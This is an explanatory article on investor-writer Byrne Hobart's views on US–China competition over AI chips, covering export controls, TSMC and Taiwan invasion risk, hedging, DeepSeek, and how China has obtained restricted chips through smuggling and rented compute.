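# Byrne Hobart on US–China AI competition, chip export controls and Taiwan

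## Byrne Hobart, The Diff and the dispute over AI chips

Byrne Hobart is an American investor and writer who founded The Diff, a newsletter on finance and technology. He has written repeatedly about the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence, and above all over the processors used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of these processors, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China through export controls, which forbid the sale of certain chips and chipmaking tools abroad or require a licence for it. Hobart, whose background is in finance, treats the contest mainly as a question of incentives, dependence and investment risk.

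### Career and method

Hobart lists digital advertising agencies, Yahoo and the cryptocurrency company 21.co as his technology background. His finance background includes SAC Capital, the hedge fund that became Point72, and two research firms, 7Park Data and M Science. Such firms sell investors "alternative data", such as card receipts and web traffic, which analysts can use to estimate a company's sales before it reports them. Nikhil Davar joined The Diff in August 2024 to work on research and new ventures. Hobart describes his readers as leaning towards software and hedge funds, and says they include six members (1.5%) of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. Many of his readers must decide what to buy, sell or build, and he writes with those decisions in mind.

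Hobart sets out his method in The Diff's *Manifesto*. He starts by assuming that people in business and markets make fairly good decisions using information that outsiders lack. When a merger or a high valuation looks foolish, he prefers to look for "the not-so-obvious reasons it might be very clever", since anyone can list the obvious objections. He also relies on asset prices, because they reflect changes in expectations long before factories do. An investor can reverse a bet on Apple almost instantly, while Apple would need a decade to reverse its bet on smartphones. Hobart acknowledges that prices do not always move in the right direction.

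The method has its risks. An analyst who looks for a clever reason behind a decision will usually find one, whether or not anybody acted on it. A price shows how investors rate a danger, but they may be wrong. Both problems are worse when a government makes the decision, because no share price tracks its aims, and when the event has few precedents, such as a war over Taiwan, which Hobart wrote about in 2020.

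On the newsletter's About page, Hobart makes two predictions relevant to the dispute over chips. He expects technology companies to become more politicised as competition between the US and China intensifies. He leaves open which American party they will side with, since their coastal culture might make them natural Democrats and their fear of regulation might make them natural Republicans. He also expects more countries to regard control of their hardware, software and energy as critical because they worry about falling into a US or Chinese orbit. The page is undated, but it describes Covid-19 as a shock whose long-term effects are only beginning, and its reader reviews date from the summer of 2020, so both predictions probably predate the first controls on AI chips. Hobart gives no deadline or quantity for either, so later events could support them much more easily than refute them.

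### The sources for his views

The best evidence of what Hobart thinks is his newsletter, because he wrote it himself, had time to revise it and dated it. However, many issues are paywalled, and the free opening of a paid issue can give a thesis without the qualifications that follow. Since August 2024, some of the research behind an issue may also be Davar's. Transcripts of interviews and podcasts are good evidence of Hobart's words, allowing for transcription errors, but his improvised remarks deserve less weight than sentences he chose to publish. Podcast producers write the episode summaries, which show that a subject came up but not which side Hobart took.

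He also discloses shareholdings, which included Nvidia in March 2026, the month he published his essay on global disorder. Nvidia shareholders gain when companies spend heavily on AI chips, and generally gain when Washington lets more of them go to China. His stake is a reason to check his arguments on those two points against evidence from people without the same interest, but it is also a sign that he backs his judgement with money.

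### How an AI chip comes about

Nvidia designs the chip and writes the software that programmers use to run it, but owns no factories. It sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. TSMC is the largest foundry, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) confirms that TSMC makes the H200, the Nvidia processor at the centre of the current dispute. Over several months, TSMC builds billions of transistors on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For the finest layers it needs lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these. The finished processor is then packaged beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of that memory, and Micron of the US makes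 most of the rest.

Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that losing or blocking one stops the stages that follow. Even a buyer with unlimited money could not replace any of these suppliers within a year or two. Programmers have built on Nvidia's software for nearly two decades, and moving to a rival's chip means rewriting and retesting their work. A new factory for leading-edge chips, those made with the most advanced process in commercial use, costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. Its owner must then learn, through long production runs, how to keep the share of defective chips low. ASML depends on specialist suppliers of mirrors and lasers who have worked with it for decades.

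The same scarcity gives the US government its leverage. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American machines or software, and the US claims legal authority over certain foreign-made products that depend on them. A Taiwanese foundry can therefore need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer. In February 2026 the machine maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment through its Korean subsidiary to a restricted Chinese company, according to the *News and Updates* of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs the controls. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows.

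### The controls from 2022 to January 2026

The policy has always had opponents, and much of the disagreement is about timing. An issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) contrasts two cases. If the important advances in AI come soon, denying China chips now limits how much AI it can run, even if Chinese companies build or copy equally good models. If those advances take ten years or more, China will probably have its own chip industry by then, and the controls may mainly have cost Nvidia revenue and sped up that industry's growth.

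The October 2022 rules required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and data-exchange speed. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated as fast as before but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-exchange limit. It kept the licence requirement for the whole of China and added products and countries, according to the trade bulletin *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply a firm headquartered in China, even if the chips go to that firm's office elsewhere. The Bureau restated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

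Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that regulators draw lines and "new chips get created right below those lines". The main limit is on a score called total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 scores just under 2,400, against about 15,800 for the H200. But its memory is faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's earlier flagship, and fast memory matters a great deal when a model is answering users.

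In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking machine, and added 140 companies to the list of firms to which exports need a licence. These measures drew less attention than the disputes over particular Nvidia chips. The notes to a podcast by Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) suggest that memory and machines may matter more than the chips themselves. The logic is that a processor adds only once to China's compute, its capacity to train and run AI models, whereas a machine lets a Chinese factory keep making processors.

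The Trump administration barred the H20 from China in April 2025 but had reversed itself by August, after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from such sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips". Guests on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discussed whether the payment amounted to a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

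On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the far stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change official in January. Until then, officials' default was to refuse such licences. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 TPP and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The newer Blackwell generation is too fast to qualify.

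The change comes with several conditions. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers since the product's launch, so a seller that has shipped a million H200s in the US may export up to half a million to China. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from chips meant for American users. In effect, the rule gives US buyers first claim on TSMC's scarce production capacity. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory, working in the United States, must test a sample from every shipment.

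The testing requirement routes H200s from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects its surcharge. The January rule contains no fee. AsiaOne reports that the chips instead face a 25% tariff when they enter the country on their way to China. An import tax probably avoids the constitutional objection to the H20 deal, although its economic effect on Nvidia is much the same. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, settled the figure with Trump in person. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Trump opened at 50%, Huang offered 15%, and they agreed on 25%.

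### The rules in late 2026

The January rule is still in force, and on 16 November 2026 the Bureau released a stricter one on remote access, in which a Chinese company rents American chips in a third country without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. About 760 H200s have that combined score. Sites that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting the machines between buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027,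 to obtain a licence.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying US-owned users. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the Commerce Secretary judged these countries to carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted. The rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that officials had declined to enforce since May 2025. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change. On 5 December the rule was still the Bureau's latest announcement. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day it took effect. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that they left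 their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

The US has approved far more chip exports to China than have arrived. Licence files that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November show approvals for nearly 580,000 H200s. Under the volume cap, Nvidia could export them all only if it had shipped about 1.16 million to American customers. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. Sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

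The most likely obstacle is the Chinese government. AsiaOne carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. That total is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion, which would buy only about 100,000 H200s at tens of thousands of dollars each. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the 600,000 estimate is too high. US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there have already crossed the border that American licences govern and now need only Chinese approval.

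Hobart's method would be to look for a good reason why Beijing keeps out chips that Chinese companies want, even though this appears to harm China. One possible reason is that every H200 kept out leaves a customer for a Chinese chipmaker, and Beijing wants to depend less on American technology. This fits his expectation that governments will come to see control of hardware as critical. Smaller countries have fewer options. The United Arab Emirates gained hardware by aligning itself more closely with the United States. In July 2026 it secured licence-free access to advanced American chips for its government and certain companies, and in return reaffirmed a promise of matching investment in AI infrastructure in the United States.

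He also expected technology companies to become more politicised, and they have, though not along the party lines he sketched. Nvidia's chief executive bargained with Trump over a share of sales, and Trump said in early December that he had considered a government stake in the company. Democrats in Congress accuse the administration of putting national security up for sale. But Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, published the Republican administration's licence files, and his committee pointed out that the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon classes as Chinese military companies.

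## Whether trade protects Taiwan, and whether investors can hedge an invasion

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and has not ruled out taking it by force. Hobart wrote about that danger in *Taiwan and Supply Chain Frenmity*, published in The Diff on 4 December 2020, almost two years before the first US controls on AI chips. He argued that business ties made a war enormously costly for China, but that the ties were weakening. In 2022 an interviewer asked him how an investor might prepare for an invasion, and he found that question much harder.

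### How Taiwanese factories moved to China

Hobart's history begins after the Second World War, when Japan and South Korea steered bank loans to large companies in industries such as steel and chemicals, while Taiwan grew through many tiny manufacturers that made labour-intensive goods for export. As wages rose in Japan, Japanese trading companies moved simple work to Taiwan, such as making shoes and assembling electronics. Hobart puts textile workers' monthly pay in the mid-1960s at $333 in America, $69 in Japan and $23 in Taiwan.

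Small firms did best where products changed often. Korean conglomerates could make long runs of identical bicycles more cheaply but could not keep up with the variety customers wanted. Nike ordered its high-volume shoes from Korea and its specialty lines from Taiwan. Success eventually made Taiwan too rich to compete on price. By then China was opening its economy, and its output per head was still only $320 in 1990. Taiwanese owners moved their factories there, some before Taiwanese law allowed it. Taiwan's share of US shoe imports fell from 30% in 1987 to 3% in 1992, but American buyers were mostly still dealing with the same suppliers.

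Hobart thinks TSMC fits this history, although it began as a joint venture with the government and needed a great deal of capital. Just as a Taiwanese shoe factory would work for Adidas or Nike, TSMC would make chips for anybody's device, an attitude he calls "mercenary agnosticism". Taiwan had also become rich enough to pay for chip factories out of its own savings. By 2020 TSMC had more than half of the foundry market and three times the share of its nearest competitor. Because it served everyone, American and Chinese companies had come to depend on the same factories.

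### The argument from trade ties

Hobart moves from this history to the risk of war in four steps:

1. Chinese local officials have growth targets to meet, and they meet them partly thanks to Taiwanese business. Hobart calls this the "Local Province Conflict of Interest Theory". He models it on the "Golden Arches" theory, which holds that countries with close economic ties, such as a shared taste for McDonald's, do not fight each other.
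2. China relies on its consumer electronics industry, and that industry relies on TSMC.
3. A war would therefore be "murderously expensive, at least for now".
4. The protection lasts only while China needs Taiwan's chips. Anyone worried about war should therefore watch chip-equipment billings, the sales of chipmaking machines by country, more closely than troop counts or missile speeds.

In 2020 Chinese manufacturers were investing much more in chipmaking capacity than Taiwanese ones, and Hobart called this a worrying sign. He added that a company can spend heavily on machines and still fail to make competitive chips, and gave Intel as an example.

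### Whether the cost would stop Beijing

The argument is weakest where it relies on local officials, because they do not decide whether to go to war. The Communist Party's top leaders do, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. Beijing has also overruled local interests on matters it considered important. From 2020, it restricted borrowing by property developers even though local governments relied partly on land sales for revenue. Hobart conceded that Taiwanese ownership of Chinese factories mattered less than it once had. His theory explains why provinces welcomed Taiwanese firms through decades of political hostility better than it explains the absence of an invasion.

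Fourteen months after the essay appeared, Russia invaded Ukraine. Both countries had McDonald's restaurants, and Russia supplied more than 40% of the European Union's imported gas. The invasion disproves any rule that trade prevents war, but Hobart had claimed only that trade makes war expensive. China's position also differs from Russia's, since Russia could sell its oil to India and China instead, while a Chinese phone maker could not replace TSMC. The more troubling lesson is that a Chinese leader, like Vladimir Putin, could either underestimate the cost or accept it for a political aim.

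China's aims in Taiwan are also largely political. A *Taipei Times* article quoted in Fortune (2023) points out that "China wanted Taiwan long before TSMC was churning out chips". The article was attacking a proposal in the US Army War College's journal that the United States threaten to blow up TSMC's factories if China invaded. The threat is an extreme version of Hobart's deterrent, as it is meant to make conquest unprofitable by guaranteeing the loss of the chips. A reply in the same journal objected that the United States would be offering to help a partner destroy the one industry that gives that partner economic weight. The *Taipei Times* objection weakens Hobart's argument less than the proposal, because he assumed only that losing the chips would hurt China, not that China wants Taiwan for them.

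It is hard to dispute that an invasion would hurt China economically, even if it succeeded. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, notes that in 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran war games in which the United States and its allies repelled an invasion with heavy losses. But in *Trade, Tariffs, and Tech* he argues that for the economy "it hardly matters who wins or loses", because China would drop out of global supply chains either way.

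A blockade might give China control of TSMC without destroying its factories. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which China cuts off the island without landing troops, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Beijing then offers to buy 51% of the company and, if Taiwan accepts, to let ships and aircraft through again. Washington has to choose between accepting the deal and firing the first shot. Hobart's reasoning is about open conflict and applies much less to this kind of pressure.

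### Thompson's case for keeping China dependent

In early 2026, Thompson turned the idea of protective dependence into a policy in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he argues, China's best move would be to take TSMC out of action, which it could do with missiles, without invading. He would therefore let Nvidia sell chips to China and let Huawei and other Chinese companies order directly from TSMC, but ban sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese factories so that the dependence lasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling such chips to China and has compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

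Amodei fears what China could do with the chips, while Thompson fears what it might do if it had no stake in the factories. Thompson's reasoning applies to Hobart's essay too, because Washington had cut Huawei off from TSMC three months before Hobart published it. Later controls cut China off from most advanced AI chips. They largely spared consumer electronics, the industry Hobart named, and Chinese factories still build phones and laptops around processors from TSMC. A war would therefore still hurt China badly, but its AI companies now have less to lose than they would without the controls.

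Thompson's policy also needs Beijing's cooperation, and the H200s held up in Hong Kong suggest that it may not get it.

### Chip-equipment billings since 2020

SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, compiles the equipment billings that Hobart recommended watching. SEMI (2026) put worldwide equipment sales at $135.1 billion for 2025. 박 (2026), in *한국 반도체 장비 매출 1년 새 54% 급증*, reported SEMI's regional figures for the second quarter of 2026. The table's regional figures for 2024 are calculated backward from SEMI's growth rates.

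| Billings, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 49.5 | 49.3 | 11.9 |
| Taiwan | 16.6 | 31.5 | 10.9 |
| South Korea | 20.5 | 25.8 | 9.1 |
| North America | 13.6 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| World | 117.1 | 135.1 | 40.5 |
| China's total as a multiple of Taiwan's | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

China still spends the most on chipmaking equipment, but its lead over Taiwan has nearly gone because the AI boom raised Taiwan's spending by 90% in 2025 while China's stayed flat. By Hobart's measure, the danger has therefore eased since 2024. The gap could widen again, since Taiwan's spending is uneven. TechNews' *AI 旺、全球晶片設備銷售額破紀錄；韓國超越台灣* (2026) reported that Taiwan fell behind South Korea in the first quarter of 2026 and that China had been the largest market for 12 consecutive quarters. Global billings reached a record $48.84 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes'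 *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). SEMI expects China to remain the largest buyer through 2028.

Totals like these are a rough guide to dependence because they mix very different machines. China's purchases in 2025 went mainly to mature processes, which make chips for products such as cars and appliances, with some going to advanced capacity. Taiwan's went largely to chips for AI and other heavy computing. A new mature-process factory makes China less dependent on foreign suppliers of ordinary chips, but it cannot replace TSMC's best chips.

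The totals also leave out who made the machines, which matters if the worry is that commercial ties are weakening. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, cites an estimate by Jiwei, a Chinese research firm, that domestic machines make up about 23% of what Chinese chipmakers spend on equipment and 35% of the equipment installed. The difference probably means Chinese machines are cheaper on average. US controls and a worldwide shortage of equipment have sped up the switch to domestic suppliers. China's billings could therefore stay flat even as the country becomes harder to cut off.

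TSMC has become more dominant since Hobart wrote. *The Taiwan Risk Premium*, by the investment platform Paasa, puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 64.9% in the third quarter of 2024, and the research firm TrendForce put it at about 70% in mid-2025. The larger TSMC's share, the more harm a war would do to every country that buys chips, including the United States.

China has now outspent Taiwan for years without attacking it. This does not refute Hobart, who offered billings as a sign of weakening restraint and set no date for a war. He discussed Taiwan again in February 2025 on his podcast with Erik Torenberg, in the episode *US vs China's Strategies, Uber's Growth Model, AI Supply Chains* (Hobart and Torenberg, 2025). The producers' summary describes relations between Taiwan and China as "surprisingly stable but tense", despite talk of imminent conflict. That description is compatible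 with his essay, in which commercial ties sustain an awkward arrangement, but it does not explain the stability.

### Hobart's answer on hedging

In *Byrne Hobart*, a December 2022 podcast episode, the host Dwarkesh Patel asked how someone could be "long AI", meaning invested in its success, while hedging against an invasion of Taiwan. A hedge is an investment that should gain when another one loses. Hobart answered off the cuff in the last minutes of a long interview, and began by calling the question "really hard".

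He first suggested South Korea's chip factories. He noted that they do not make the same chips as Taiwan's, but thought Korea was the country most likely to catch up if Taiwan were no longer an option. He then named Intel and TSMC itself as "sort of America's last hopes". If an invasion looked increasingly likely, he said, the United States might bring TSMC's best engineers to Arizona, much as Operation Paperclip brought German scientists to America after the Second World War. TSMC's shares would then keep some of their value even though the company had lost valuable assets. This plan needs plenty of warning, because a surprise attack would leave the engineers in Taiwan.

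Hobart's main advice was to "separate the invasion bet from the AI bet" and to think harder about the invasion, which probably matters more in the long run. An investor could choose AI shares on their merits, then decide separately how large a loss from a war they could bear, and hold less or buy protection accordingly. One form of protection is a put option, which lets its owner sell a share at a fixed price however far the market falls. Earlier in the interview, while discussing the trading firm Jane Street, Hobart noted that such options help only if the firm that sold them can still pay in a crisis.

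He ended by doubting that a hedge would matter at all. In the minutes before a meteor strikes, he said, government bonds may do better than shares, but nobody cares. The comparison suits a war between nuclear powers but fits a blockade poorly, because most of the world's investors would still have pensions to fund and debts to pay. In the Baker Institute's scenario, TSMC loses 57% of its value before any fighting starts, and a hedge against that loss would be well worth having.

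### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and are not Hobart's. Suppose the chance of an invasion is 10%. TSMC's shares return 80% in peace and lose 90% in an invasion, so their expected return is 0.9 × 80% − 0.1 × 90% = 63%. Korean chip shares return 50% in peace. In an invasion they either gain 20%, because customers rush to the surviving factories, or lose 60%, because the war wrecks the whole industry.

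| Holding | Peace | Invasion | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC only | +80% | −90% | +63% |
| Korean shares, if war helps them | +50% | +20% | +47% |
| Korean shares, if war hurts them | +50% | −60% | +39% |
| Half TSMC, half Korean, if war helps Korea | +65% | −35% | +55% |
| Half TSMC, half Korean, if war hurts Korea | +65% | −75% | +51% |
| Half TSMC, half cash | +40% | −45% | +31.5% |

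Korean shares are a hedge only if they rise in a war. If they fall, an investor who splits the money between TSMC and Korea could lose 75% in an invasion, while one who holds half TSMC and half cash loses 45%. Even if Korean shares gain 20%, it takes $4.50 of them to make up the loss on each dollar of TSMC. An investor who cared only about expected returns would hold TSMC alone until the chance of invasion passed about 21%.

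The bad outcome is more likely for some Korean companies than for others because of how AI processors are built. Without TSMC's processors, much of SK Hynix's high-bandwidth memory would have no use. Samsung sells the same kind of memory but also runs a foundry, so it could lose memory sales and gain foundry business. Both companies operate factories in China, and South Korea would be close to any fighting.

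### Korea, Intel and Arizona since 2022

Korean chipmakers have done well since Hobart mentioned them. World chip revenue reached a record $425 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 31.4% in three months, on AI demand and strong memory prices, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in *Global semiconductor revenue hits record US$425B in 2Q26* (Chen, 2026). Samsung and SK Hynix are expanding to meet demand for AI memory, and 박 links this to a 54% rise in Korean equipment billings over the year. An investor who followed Hobart's suggestion would have had a stake in the AI boom. But the gains came in peacetime and from supplying the same boom as TSMC, so they don't show how Korean shares would behave in a war.

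Intel has improved but has not become a replacement for TSMC. Thompson judged in Stratechery that it had not fully caught up but was "at least in the ballpark". It lacks customers because getting a chip to work on a new manufacturing process takes years, and a company that moves to Intel risks a worse product and delays. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, which fits Hobart's description of the company as a national hope, but government ownership does not bring in orders.

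TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production in late 2024. But in early 2026 Arizona made only some of TSMC's advanced chips, and Thompson notes that these had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. An invasion would therefore have cut off American-made chips as well. Production is also moving to America slowly by Hobart's preferred statistic, equipment billings, which were about three times as high in Taiwan as in all of North America, both in 2025 and in the second quarter of 2026.

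Thompson doubts that fear of war will change this, because companies are reluctant to pay for insurance against something that may never happen. He thinks the shortage of chips is more likely to. TSMC raised its capital spending by 37% to $41 billion in 2025 and planned $52–56 billion for 2026, but a new factory takes two to three years to build, so the extra supply will mostly arrive in 2028 and 2029. Until then AI companies will lose sales because they can't get enough chips, which gives them a reason to help Samsung or Intel become a real competitor to TSMC. If that happened, investors would have something closer to the hedge Patel asked about, but Taiwan might be less safe because the United States would have less reason to defend it.

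## Chinese AI under export controls

Searches of The Diff and Hobart's podcast found no explicit judgment from him on the export controls, and his 2020 essay on Taiwan predates them. He came closest to the subject in three podcast episodes with Erik Torenberg in early 2025, which covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (28 January), barriers to trade (19 February), and AI and China's technological ambitions (25 March). The producers' summaries of the first two episodes contain claims, though not in Hobart's own words. The published list of topics for the third includes no opinions (Torenberg and Hobart, 2025).

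### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers and that came close to OpenAI's best public model on math and coding tests. Anyone could download it. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $589 billion, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Investors feared that if a Chinese company could build such a model with so few chips, everyone would need fewer of them.

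Hobart and Torenberg (2025) discussed the fall the next day in *Markets React to DeepSeek, Threads vs X, and Stargate Announcement*. According to the summary, DeepSeek had shown "impressive optimization with limited resources", but US companies kept an advantage in hardware and depth of talent that would let them catch up as they invested more in AI infrastructure.

DeepSeek's optimisation was largely a response to American rules. The company trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for China after October 2022. An H800 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed of an H100. Large models are split across many chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave chips idle. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company reduced this waiting. It built V3 from many specialised parts, so each fragment of text uses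 only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also limited how many machines could process each fragment and scheduled data transfers to run while the chips were calculating.

DeepSeek had more resources than the headlines suggested. It put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, based on renting the chips at $2 an hour. The blogger thezvi, in *DeepSeek*, objected that people were treating the computing cost of one V3 run as the full cost of creating R1. The $5.6 million excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Buying the chips would cost about $60 million at $30,000 each.

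Hobart's explanation for the size of the fall, as the summary reports it, was that hedge funds cut related positions when volatility rises. The selling can spread like this:

1. Bad news pushes Nvidia's price down sharply, which raises its volatility, the typical size of its daily moves.
2. Many funds limit the risk they take as well as the dollars they invest. The risk of a position is roughly its size multiplied by its volatility, so if volatility doubles, the fund must halve the position to stay within its limit.
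3. Other shares that investors bought as a bet on AI begin to move with Nvidia. Owning several of them now spreads the risk less, so the fund sells those too.
4. These sales lower prices and raise volatility again, which pushes other funds over their limits.
5. The selling ends when the funds have cut enough, or when investors without such limits decide that the shares are cheap.

Suppose a fund holds $100 million each of Nvidia and a power company. Both stocks typically move 3% a day, with a correlation of 0.5 (a correlation of 1 means they move in lockstep). The portfolio then typically moves about $5.2 million a day, which is the most the fund's rules allow. If the daily moves double to 6% and the correlation rises to 0.9, the portfolio's typical daily move rises to $11.7 million. To get back under its limit, the fund must sell about $56 million of each stock, even if nothing has changed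 at the power company.

Power companies fell even harder than Nvidia that Monday, with Constellation Energy losing about 21% and Vistra 28%. This fits Hobart's explanation, but investors also had an ordinary reason to sell, since AI that needs fewer chips needs less electricity. Nvidia's 9% rise on Tuesday is better evidence for him. The stock recovered more than two-fifths of its loss with little new information, as one would expect if some sellers had been forced to sell. The fear that AI would need fewer chips proved wrong, and by 2026 AI companies could not get enough of them.

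### Rerouted trade and rented chips

In the February episode, according to the summary, Hobart and Torenberg argued that globalisation is not really reversing. Companies adapt to trade barriers through legal structures, for example by routing Chinese goods through Vietnam. US tariffs depend on a product's country of origin. If a company ships Chinese parts to Vietnam and does enough assembly there, customs officers treat the product as Vietnamese. Recorded imports from China fall, although much of the work still happens in China.

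Hobart's example is about ordinary goods, so applying it to AI chips is an inference. It would suggest that the controls affect how China gets compute, and at what price, more than how much it gets. China has obtained restricted chips, or the use of them, in at least three ways.

Some AI chips reach China through smuggling. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that Chinese cloud companies and marketplaces offered H100s "in relevant quantities", though fewer than China wanted, because dealers had re-exported the chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

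Another way around the controls is to order from TSMC through other companies. Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers this way, according to SemiAnalysis, which named the chip designers Bitmain and Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. SemiAnalysis considered the volume low compared with what Huawei was getting from SMIC, China's largest foundry. But in a March 2025 report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI processors. SemiAnalysis therefore seems to have understated how much Huawei got from TSMC.

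Renting chips is closest to Hobart's Vietnamese example, because it was a legal way to get what the rules were meant to deny. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across South-East Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. The US rule of November 2026 targets this business and also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC.

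The comparison with tariffs is imperfect because a factory in Vietnam still belongs to its owner after a tariff changes, while a Chinese company that rents chips abroad can lose access to them when Washington changes a licence rule. Smuggled chips are much harder to take back. If the November rule works, China's gain from rented compute will have been temporary, so it matters a great deal how fast the US writes such rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, inferred from the official announcement that the Commerce Department had resisted the November rule "to the bitter end".

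### The dispute over whether controls work

Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded to the market panic in January 2025 with an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability falls several-fold every year, and that V3 was roughly on this trend. Companies spend the savings on training better models, so chips remain as valuable as before. Amodei expected the most capable systems of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips, which China could not obtain if the controls held. DeepSeek had also bought its H800s when they were legal, so its success is weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed. Allen similarly blamed loopholes and weak enforcement more than the idea of controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

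John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution drew nearly the opposite lesson in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He argued that scarcity pushes Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods, and that a ban on American chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise struggle to win. Jensen Huang made the commercial version of this argument until he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce*, 2026). In April he had called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. It expected a $5.5 billion charge from the H20 ban alone, Kahn reported in *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough* (2025).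 Amodei has a commercial interest too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies. Kahn also reported the intermediate view of Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that controls are useful but not a complete solution.

thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, accused Huang of trying to have it both ways. Huang argued that Nvidia's sales would not affect how much compute China had, but also that they would decide whether Chinese programmers kept using CUDA, Nvidia's software. The two claims are consistent if Huawei can supply whatever Nvidia does not. So the dispute depends largely on how many good chips China can make for itself, and on whether it would have tried as hard without the controls.

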